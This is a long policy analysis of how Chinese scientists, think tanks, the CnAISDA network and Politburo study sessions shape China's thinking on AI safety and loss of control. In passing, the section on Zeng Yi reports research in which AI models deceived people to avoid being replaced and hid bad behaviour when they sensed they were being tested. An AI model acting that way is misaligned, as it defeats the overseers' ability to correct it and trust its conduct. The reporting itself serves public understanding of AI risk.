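In June 2025 Yao said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He again asked for attention to existential risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes these remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and lists him among the leaders of CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, and it chose its quotations to show that China might cooperate.

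Yao does not always raise the subject. On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must prevent loss of control, Yao spoke there about AI in science. China Newsweek headlined its report *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning", 2026), but the warning it reported was that universities such as Tsinghua and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will fall behind unless they adapt. He expected AI to become a member of the research team rather than only a tool. A forum on scientific discovery was not an obvious place to discuss extinction, so the topic's absence from his talk is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

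Other academicians make AI sound less formidable. Wu Hequan of the engineering academy said in a March 2026 interview that large models are essentially language models, which calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. He was discussing how to limit the risks of AI agents, and his remarks appeared in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Someone who holds this view can support strict rules for agents today without expecting a machine ever to overpower people.

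Gong Ke, a prominent scientist and educator, states the priority on development most plainly. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), published in October, he said that failing to develop AI was the greatest danger, and that China could not stand still waiting for absolute safety. He favours rules that adapt quickly and ethical standards that engineers build into their designs. His position is close to the party's own, and a leader who dislikes a petition from Yao or Fang can cite it as a respectable scientific reason to set the petition aside.

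Public statements are an imperfect guide to what these people believe. Scientists generally avoid contradicting party policy, though they have more freedom where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Some may talk about safety to look far-sighted. But many of the warnings collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from speeches in Chinese to audiences in China, with no publicity abroad, so scientists are unlikely to have made them mainly to reassure foreigners.

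### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

In June 2024 Xi replied to a letter from Yao, who had returned from the United States to teach at Tsinghua twenty years earlier. In the reply, which state media published, Xi praised Yao's teaching and research. He encouraged Yao to keep finding ways to train innovative scientists in China, bring disciplines together and help the country become self-reliant in science and technology, but did not mention the dangers of AI.

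The text of Xi's letter does not support the view of some foreign commentators that it hints at sympathy with Yao's fears. Xi writes public letters of encouragement to many people, and in July 2023 he sent one to a group of academicians and other experts who give popular science talks. The reply shows that a letter from Yao could reach Xi's office and get an answer, and that Yao still had official favour eight months after signing the statement about existential risk. Yao's own letter is not public, so it is not known whether he wrote anything about risk.

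### Is there a petition on AI catastrophe?

No petition by academicians on catastrophic AI risk appears to be publicly known. None of the 33 titles in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 2026 collection concerns the subject. Three are proposals about computing: a secure computing industry, Chinese-led technical standards and a large project on "digital space". In the preface, the academy lists planning for AI to transform the scientific disciplines among its examples of successful advice.

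The collection is a poor test, however. At least one of its reports dates from 2020 and took six years to appear. If the academy kept to that pace, a petition written after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would not be in print before the end of 2028, and the academy might never publish a sensitive one. The 2023 statement that Yao signed is the nearest public equivalent, with specific demands and eminent signatories, but it was addressed to governments around the world, not the party centre. Fang's four rules would fit in a letter to Xi, but he presented them at a conference on language technology, and there is no public sign that he has sent them to the leadership.

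## Which think tanks and policy scholars advise on AI risk?

The Chinese policy advisers who warn most openly of AI catastrophe work mainly at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Institutes that belong to ministries have more direct access to officials, but in their public work they have mostly given this danger low priority or focused on other risks. Since February 2025, people from both groups have worked together in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

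### When advisers have influence

Mokry found that experts' influence on foreign policy depended on both their closeness to the party-state and the leadership's demand for advice, so an adviser with good access may still have no effect. She classed experts as close if they had formal ties to official bodies, sat on government advisory groups, held official honours and met policymakers often. To judge demand, she examined research funding, policy documents and leaders' speeches.

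Officials sought more advice from think tanks and less from university scholars. Under a 2015 central guideline, government agencies were to consult think tanks through hearings and seminars, and state funding for think tanks appears to have grown. University scholars had received generous grants and debated fairly openly since 2013, but in 2016 Xi gave a speech that tightened political control over universities. Investigations and dismissals of scholars rose sharply from 2017.

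The Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies benefited from the demand for think tanks. Both answer to local governments, and their staff usually met central officials only at lower-level seminars. Their analysts identified faults in the way the world economy is governed and explained how China's Belt and Road programme could help reform it. Mokry finds that this work influenced the government's growing emphasis on reform.

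Some university scholars with strong official connections had influence even after demand fell. In 2016 Wang Yiwei urged China to learn from the United States and offer solutions to international problems, while Guo Shuyong described China's growing ability to take part in global security governance. Mokry credits such scholars with helping to shape the global initiatives on development, security and civilisation that Xi announced from 2021. The evidence for this is weaker, because five years passed between Wang's argument and the first initiative, and officials could easily have thought of such a general idea themselves.

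If AI policy works the same way, a specialist who already advises a ministry can influence it at almost any time, while an outsider needs the leadership to ask for help first. The leadership has asked about AI safety in general terms. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that set policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI came two years later, and the contributors doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it.

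### Institutes inside the party and state

The Central Party School trains senior officials and reports directly to the Central Committee. It has published no well-known work on catastrophic AI risk, but its teachers have an unusual opportunity to raise the subject with future leaders.

The Development Research Center advises the State Council and organises the annual China Development Forum. At a session on AI governance in March 2026, Li Meng, a former vice minister of science, said China must firmly prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape human control. He also wanted to move from "AGI anxiety" to a future in which people and machines evolve together, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary (2026). Li was a guest speaker, so his remarks show that the centre gives the subject a platform, but they don't show what it tells the State Council.

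The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) belongs to the Ministry of State Security, whose minister called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Li, a senior staff member at CICIR, wrote *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) about Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Its American developer, Anthropic, announced it in April 2026 and restricted access for fear of misuse. Li wrote that this restriction created an "exclusive AI club" that shut out most countries, and concluded that China urgently needs independent technology. Li did not discuss whether people might lose control of such a system.

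The article was written in English for foreign readers, and CICIR's secret reports may have a different emphasis. Other security specialists have discussed the danger directly. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing group Concordia AI, reports that an expert at a leading national security think tank warned that humans could lose control of AI.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) answers to the industry ministry. It helps write technical standards and tests AI models, so its opinions can become requirements for companies even if no leader reads its reports. In November 2025 it published a 58-page study of AI safety that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely soon and depends on immature technology. It gave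 data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority, although it considered them much less severe.

This method favours harms that already happen, because an unprecedented disaster scores low on two of the three measures, however severe it would be. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. AI Safety in China found that the study omitted chemical, biological and nuclear risks, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

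CAICT's evidence on cyberattacks was much more concrete. Its staff tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. Officials can act on a figure like that, but no comparable figure exists for the probability of losing control of AI.

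CAICT has since broadened its safety benchmark. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. Results for these risks may take longer to appear. In May 2025 CAICT published benchmark results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

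Yu's article for the party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 was also cautious. Yu wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". He used the phrase to describe how quickly companies now release better models, not to warn about runaway systems, and he saw the pace as a chance for China to catch up. The dangers he discussed were the unclear permissions of a popular agent app, leaks of sensitive information, attacks on the app's software, and public worry about jobs.

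### The social science academy and the universities

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) also answers to the State Council, but its scholars have more room to propose policies of their own. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar there, wants a law letting the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cites leading scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He would set strict conditions for using the power to prevent abuse.

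Zhou's "safety valve" would be easier for leaders to accept than an immediate halt, because it gives the State Council a new power and postpones the decision about whether to use it. But he wants it to follow a comprehensive AI law, and he concedes that Chinese legal scholars do not agree that the country needs one. The national legislature has not treated such a law as urgent either.

Tsinghua University's centres answer to the university, whose leaders are generally party officials. The centres rely on their staff's personal connections to reach the government. The Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, is led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to the Chinese edition of the centre's June 2026 collection. The talks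 have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and each side has published three reports on terminology.

The centre explains in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) that Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" in AI and generally use the phrase to mean the opposite of control. A scholar who uses it in a short internal report therefore cannot assume that an official will take it to mean a system that resists correction.

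The centre's unofficial talks may become more useful now that the US and Chinese governments are preparing official ones. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, two years after their governments last held them. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argued in *Foreign Policy* in September that the two governments should manage shared risks and build technical trust. Scholars who have spent years in unofficial talks could help Chinese diplomats prepare, and could use that opportunity to explain catastrophic risk to them.

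Fudan University in Shanghai has a newer centre for AI governance, which opened during the 2025 World AI Conference. Its philosophers take superintelligence seriously but give officials little they can use. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, which Yang (2026) wrote with colleagues and with advice from a CASS scholar, treats artificial superintelligence as an increasingly practical problem. It distinguishes familiar harms, such as deception and misuse, from changes to how humans exist, which it calls "spherical risk" after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. The paper proposes an "ethicist AI" to help people and machines form ethical contracts, and leaves people to settle any conflicts. It does not explain how to enforce such a contract against a machine more capable than its human partners.

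### Private groups

Private groups have no ministry above them to forward their reports. Concordia AI, the best known of these groups on AI safety, organises expert discussions, follows Chinese policy and tests models. In July 2025 it and the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing the most serious AI risks. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole. Under it, developers should set warning levels (yellow lines) and stricter red lines, and reduce risks before a model crosses them.

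The partnership gives Concordia's ideas a respectable official sponsor. *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper have also covered its platform for monitoring AI risks. *AI Safety in China* reports that in a July 2026 update, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. An official could learn of these results from the press or from the Shanghai laboratory. No public evidence shows that a Concordia report has reached a Politburo member, but in 2018 Xi issued a pishi on a report from a Shenzhen think tank that, like Concordia, was private.

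### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who once helped the government understand academic dishonesty, is now among its most important outside advisers on AI. He advises the State Council and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which included keeping AI under human control at all times.

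Xue has endorsed much stronger warnings abroad. He co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". According to MIRI, in April 2026 he joined a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders on the existential threat of AI, where he called existing regional and bilateral agreements fragmented and less effective than they should be. By Mokry's measures he is close to the state, so he could have influence even if the leadership showed little interest. What he tells the State Council in private is unknown.

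Zeng Yi is more outspoken. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and runs a city-level AI safety institute in Beijing. He also sits on the national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. At the Sanders panel he said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

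Zeng made a similar argument to a party audience in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper. One of the paper's commentators interviewed him for page seven of the 9 January 2026 issue. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks of superintelligence. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match human intentions. He said that even a small error in those goals could become catastrophic in a powerful enough system, and that the usual way of teaching models human values, by rewarding answers that people prefer, would probably fail.

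Zeng supported this with research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, or hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He told *People's Daily* that safety must be the "first principle" of development, and that nobody should weaken it to make a model more capable. He hoped that a superintelligent system would develop empathy and moral intuition. That plan is much less definite than an external power to shut the system down, and he did not say how to tell real empathy from the deception he had described.

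On 12 February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried English excerpts from the interview, including Zeng's view that it is wiser to go a little slower and make AI safe than to rush for quick results. The excerpts left out the research on deception and the interviewer's remark that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor, which Zeng was answering when he called for slowing down. He said that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty to prevent reckless development, praised China's approach to governance and did not ask the Chinese government to restrict Chinese companies. Publication in *People's Daily* shows that editors considered a general call for caution acceptable, but not that Xi agreed with it or even read it.

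Zeng also has a route to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which organises the annual World Internet Conference. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the conference with about 40 other experts. They warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed shared safety tests, international early warnings, and emergency procedures for stopping dangerous experiments or withdrawing models. But the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the political figures there showed little sign of taking up the experts' concern.

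Zeng's group kept working on the subject, and in March 2026 he presented more than 50 experts with plans for a report on frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The committee's advisers at the meeting included Gong Ke, who thinks the greatest danger is failing to develop AI. A report that has to satisfy both men may well be milder than one Zeng would write alone.

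### The founding of CnAISDA

CnAISDA grew out of Chinese experts' wish to join a new international network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first national institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. China still had no official institute in November 2024, when the network's ten members held their first meeting in San Francisco.

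Sources disagree about when CnAISDA began because its name is older than the organisation. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A website with almost the same name was online that month, but it listed no people or member institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that experts in Beijing said in the following weeks that China had not yet announced its institute. A new website listing the members was online by 6 February 2025, and the association held its launch event in Paris on 11 February, during the AI Action Summit. February 2025 is therefore the best founding date, and CnAISDA's own members use it.

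Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents to reconstruct this history. They identify Xue, Zeng, Fu Ying and the academician Andrew Yao as the main figures. Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she announced it at an event in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The eight founding members are:

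- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also belongs to the industry ministry

The last of these has little experience of AI safety. It coordinates industry bodies such as the semiconductor association, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests. With a network, the government also avoided having to choose between rival institutes. Zeng's own safety institute in Beijing is not a member.

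At the launch, Xue said the association would represent China in dialogue and cooperation with foreign AI safety institutes, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2025). The founding document proposed that countries work together to stop terrorists from using AI and to limit the spread of dangerous models. It also called for scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks".

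The Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold would require someone to decide in advance how much danger is unacceptable, which a general duty to warn leaves open. The association also orders its name differently for each audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### What CnAISDA can do

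CnAISDA has no public legal power to inspect a company, stop a model's release or issue a binding rule. In October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 employees. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government supports the association. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

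The association's influence at home therefore depends on its members. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory can test models, and Xue can speak to the State Council. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice abroad, though they see Xi's call for AI risk warnings, two months after the launch, as a possible sign of its influence. Government backing still helps the scholars by making catastrophic risk an acceptable subject for official meetings.

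The association's most substantial public act came on 26 July 2025, when its members presented voluntary safety commitments for companies at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT had led an earlier version, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Companies that sign the new version promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits, cooperate internationally, and study the risks of misuse in frontier fields.

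The full text, which the security news site Secrss reprinted, does not mention loss of control. It asks companies to set "realistic" baselines for risk but does not ask them to stop development if a model exceeds them. DeepSeek, perhaps China's best-known AI developer, signed the 2024 version but not the new one. By then, none of the Chinese companies that had made similar international promises after the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and foreign companies' compliance was patchy too.

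On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao, who had spoken that day about AI in science, named loss of control during long tasks, misuse and the erosion of human thinking as the three main risks. Researchers presented new safety tests and a way to grade how well organisations manage AI safety, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The meeting's published account mentions no new powers for the association.

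### How foreign ideas reach these advisers

Many of these scholars developed their public position alongside foreign colleagues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the most important of these exchanges, began in Oxford in October 2023. The founders were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and usually agree on a joint statement. Xue signed two of the first three statements.

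At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). Security officials already understand this kind of danger. Yao and Zhang both signed the statement. It was addressed to governments everywhere, but Chinese officials can consult these two familiar scientists about the claim.

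Western researchers also travel to China to make the case in person. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe discussing loss of control with Chinese counterparts during a visit in spring 2026. These meetings can inform an adviser, but an official who distrusts American motives may discount advice that seems to have come from such a visit.

Ideas also spread through the Chinese press without any meeting. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) analysed more than 60 mainland pieces about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Two of the essays, one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the scenario *AI 2027*, probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. About 85 per cent of the pieces summarised the essays without taking a side.

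Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors and writers made most such cuts themselves. The cuts make the technical warning safer for a Chinese scholar to repeat, but they also hide the authors' political aims from readers.

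Duff suggests that academics, journalists and company researchers may carry these ideas into regulation, as the analyst Matt Sheehan found in earlier work on China's AI rules. There is still little evidence for this last step. Duff found that one state news outlet covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third, but found no other state-affiliated coverage. Most of the known readers follow technology news, and nobody has shown that the essays reached the people who select reports for Xi.

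## What happens when a scholar briefs the Politburo?

A Politburo study session is the only channel through which outsiders can be certain that an expert's argument reached Xi, because Xinhua announces the subject and names the lecturer. Two sessions have dealt with AI, one in October 2018 and one in April 2025. Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks at the 2025 session, and some foreign analysts concluded that China's AI safety scholars were gaining influence. Whether they were right depends partly on how much a lecturer can say beyond what the leaders have already decided to hear.

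The practice grew out of law lectures that legal scholars gave in the 1980s in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, traces those lectures to senior officials who had spent years in prison without trial under Mao, among them Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun. Hu Jintao extended the idea to every field of policy soon after he became party leader. His Politburo held its first session, on the Constitution, on 26 December 2002, and Hu promised to make the practice permanent. The Politburo has held about eight sessions a year since then, and Hart (2021), in *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 by July 2021.

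### From the choice of subject to the last rehearsal

Politburo members can propose subjects from the policy areas they oversee. The General Office, the party's commissions and major policy institutes can suggest others, often in response to current events. The Central Policy Research Office, which studies and drafts policy for the party leadership, manages the selection. Gore and Hart think Xi has the final word. He can also influence the suggestions, since he chairs many of the commissions that submit them.

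The search for a lecturer starts once the subject is settled. In the summer of 2006, Zhao Shukai, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, got an unexpected phone call from the General Office asking him to lecture in Zhongnanhai. He spoke there four months later, according to zynews.cn (2010), a Chinese news site. More often, the General Office sends the subject to an institution, which nominates someone. Sometimes it asks a ministry to find the lecturer, and the ministry asks several experts for outlines and picks the best.

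Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, reports that research teams produce the lecture texts and that some lecturers leave the writing to colleagues. Two teams may compete for the same lecture. The General Office and the Policy Research Office check the final text, and their staff attend two or three full rehearsals, where they correct the lecturer's volume, tone and pace.

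The China Daily article *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011) includes several lecturers' memories of briefing the Politburo. Zhang Baijia, a party historian, went through at least three or four drafts before his lecture in 2008. He said the lecture reflected group discussion more than his own opinions, though he thought lecturers on science and economics had more freedom than those on politics. Jia Kang, an economist who spoke about tax reform in 2010, disagreed, saying that once officials had approved his notes, he could not raise any point outside them.

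Zhou Dadi, who lectured on energy in 2005, said that when experts disagree, a lecturer may give his own opinion but must also present the other views and tell the leaders which one is mainstream. A lecturer who feared an AI catastrophe would therefore also have to present the views of academicians who think one is unlikely. Officials would also have months to tone down the warning. Even so, a fair summary of the disagreement would give Xi a fuller account of the danger than most short internal reports could.

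### The two-hour meeting

Sessions normally take place in Huairen Hall in Zhongnanhai, where 50 or 60 people sit at concentric oval tables. Ministers sit in the outer rings, Politburo members further in, and the Standing Committee nearest the centre. The general secretary sits at one end of the innermost table, facing the lecturer at the other. Everyone has a large-print copy of the lecture, and lecturers remember hearing the whole room turn the page at once, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in 2013.

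Under Hu, two lecturers usually spoke for 40 minutes each. Half an hour of questions and discussion followed, and Hu closed with ten minutes of remarks. Xi has kept this format but usually invites one lecturer, and he seems to speak for longer than Hu did. Gore estimates from the published text that Xi's speech at a November 2015 session on Marxist political economy took nearly half an hour.

Several lecturers from Hu's time remember a real discussion. Zhou Yezhong, a professor at Wuhan University, said the leaders treated no subject as off limits. Zhang Baijia and his fellow lecturer told them that economic reform was running into new difficulties, partly because other countries had become less friendly. Some leaders replied that reform had been harder at the beginning. After Qin Yaqing of China Foreign Affairs University lectured on world politics in 2004, Hu asked him about financial security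 and later discussed it with him alone. These men were describing one of the great honours of their careers, mostly to state media, so they would have had little reason to say so if the meeting had been dull or scripted.

Gore thinks the sessions have changed since then. He writes that under Hu they looked like a genuine attempt to learn, but under Xi they have become closer to a "political charade". Xi uses his closing speech to set policy on the lecture's subject, and a scholar can hardly teach someone who is about to give the authoritative statement on it. Gore had no account from inside one of Xi's sessions, so he infers much of this from the length and tone of Xi's speeches. His argument is still a good reason not to assume that the sessions are as frank as they were in 2004 or 2008.

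### The speech and what officials do with it

Xinhua's readout gives the subject, the lecturer and selected parts of the general secretary's speech. It normally leaves out the content of the lecture and the discussion. The party occasionally publishes a full speech much later, as it did in August 2020 with Xi's remarks from November 2015, so a fuller text of his 2025 remarks on AI could still appear.

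Senior officials in the ministries then study the speech. After a session on intellectual property in November 2020, for example, the head of the national patent office led staff in studying Xi's remarks. Officials may also quote a speech in policies years later. Hart found that in June 2021 the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration cited Xi's speech at an October 2019 session on blockchain in their guidance on that technology.

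General Office staff told Chinese reporters that the sessions help get policy carried out much more than they improve decisions. Lu finds this believable because preparing a lecture already brings several agencies together around the subject. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and explains party documents, likewise describes the lecture topics as both lessons for the Politburo and signals to officials across the country.

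Some lecturers claim an effect on policy. Zhang Li, an education researcher, lectured in August 2006, and the following May the government announced free places for trainee teachers at six universities. Zhou Dadi believes his 2005 lecture gave the leaders their first systematic introduction to China's energy position and prepared the way for later policy, including a binding target for energy efficiency. But he also recalls Hu saying that the lectures were meant to create common ground, not necessarily to change policy. Jia called their influence "subtle and imperceptible".

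A lecture can also lead to a government post. Jiang Xiaojuan lectured to the Politburo in 2003, the year before she joined the State Council's research office. Lu doubts that one lecture decided any appointment, but the sessions gave the leaders a chance to judge the speakers. For a scholar worried about AI, a post or a standing invitation to advise could matter more than the lecture's content.

### Who gives the lectures

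By Gore's count, scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, while 35 non-scholars lectured in Xi's first term, including ministers, provincial party secretaries and business executives. The governor of the central bank and the heads of the banking and securities regulators spoke at a session on financial security in April 2017, according to China Daily. Some sessions have no outside lecturer, and Politburo members report on their own work instead.

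These figures overstate the contrast with Hu, because many of his scholars worked for the state. Of the 87 experts who lectured between 2002 and October 2007, more than half worked for research institutes of the government, party or army, and 29 came from universities. *People's Daily* Online lists 24 of the current Politburo's first 25 sessions, with links to Xinhua's official accounts. Twenty of those sessions had a lecturer from outside the Politburo. Seven of these lecturers worked at universities, and one was an academician who ran a national laboratory. The other twelve came from party, government or military bodies, including their research institutes. The universities' share has stayed at about a third, and the main change since Hu is that serving officials now lecture too.

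Scientists have continued to give most of the briefings on technical subjects. Academicians with university posts lectured on big data in 2017, AI in 2018, blockchain in 2019 and quantum technology in 2020. AI researchers can therefore still brief the Politburo despite the shift towards officials as speakers, though the party decides which researchers to invite.

### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

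The academician Gao Wen gave the first lecture on AI on 31 October 2018, a little over a year after the government published a national plan for developing the technology. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the second on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world with the quality of its models. English versions of the readouts are in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) and in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

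| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The current state and trends of AI | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Space given to risk | One sentence on risk and another on law and ethics, near the end of a paragraph about public services | A separate paragraph, one of six on Xi's speech |
| Description of the risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
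| Measures against them | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social questions; improve laws and ethical rules | Speed up laws and ethical rules; build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI | The "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI |

The 2025 text is clearly stronger. The session's title now included supervision, and Xi now wanted ways to detect and respond to dangers, as well as rules to prevent them. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI write in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They add that such high-level documents often contain only a sentence or two on safety.

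But the wording is vaguer than it looks in English. In the Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside its own translation, Xi described the opportunities as never having existed before (*qiansuoweiyou*) and the risks as never having been encountered before (*qiansuoweiyu*). He was describing the risks as new, which doesn't mean they could be catastrophic. He gave no examples in the published summary, so he could have meant AI that escapes human control, but also fake videos, job losses or cyberattacks.

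The wording in the last row of the table matches even more closely, because the three Chinese adjectives are identical. The aims look different only because translators rendered *anquan* as "secure" in one case and "safe" in the other. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Elsewhere in the 2025 speech, Xi called for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreign governments cannot cut off.

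Most of that speech concerned development. Xi told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, use China's large supply of data, train more specialists and apply AI throughout industry. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the *Forum*, reads the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The readout does not mention agents, artificial general intelligence or even large language models, which had transformed the field in the meantime.

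### Zheng Nanning

Zheng is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of his university. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the 1980s and became known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, in which machines are trained to interpret images and other data. He was also a chief scientist in the 863 Program, which grew out of the scientists' letter of 1986. In recent years he has worked on robots and industrial automation.

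After the session, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an anonymous profile describing him as a scholar whose interests closely match the party's. In 2016 he was already recommending that China pursue basic research and practical applications together. Toner notes that his specialities are not those that drove the recent AI boom, and takes his selection as another sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest systems.

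He has spoken about the dangers of AI in general terms, calling it a double-edged sword and saying that people have used technology to hold back society and even to "cause disasters for humanity". He wants philosophers, lawyers and other scholars of the humanities to help deal with the risks, and asks scientists not to exaggerate or play down what AI can do.

Since at least 2016, Zheng has also named three great challenges for the field: making machines learn without a teacher, making them understand the world as people do, and giving them self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. The third goal is very close to the conscious AI that Zhang Bo fears. These remarks don't show what Zheng told the Politburo, but they give little reason to think he went there to warn of losing control.

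### Sessions since April 2025

The public lists include no later session on AI. The list kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, runs to the 27th session, on military modernisation, held on 30 July 2026. Neither that list nor the one from *People's Daily* Online includes the 26th session or covers the months since July. The other sessions after Zheng's dealt with party discipline, religion, the internet, future industries and natural disasters.

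Two of them came close to the subject. In November 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, lectured on governing the internet, and in January 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, lectured on future industries. Yu has publicly stressed chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so he was well placed to mention them. But his lecture was about how to develop new industries, and according to CSIS's summary, Xi's speech was about using China's competitive advantages to achieve breakthroughs in those industries.

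Yu's lecture also gives CAICT a direct link to the top leaders, which most AI safety researchers lack. If the Politburo asks for another lecture on AI, the institute's "medium-low" rating for loss of control could influence its members more than the starker warnings of Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi.

### Did AI safety scholars influence the 2025 wording?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees the 2025 speech as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. In the *Forum* he took it as a sign that CnAISDA was gaining real influence. ChinaTalk goes further, writing that the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan was "finding resonance at the very top". Its main evidence is that CnAISDA, at its launch in Paris, had called for early warning of catastrophic or existential AI risks ten weeks before Xi called for early warning of AI risks.

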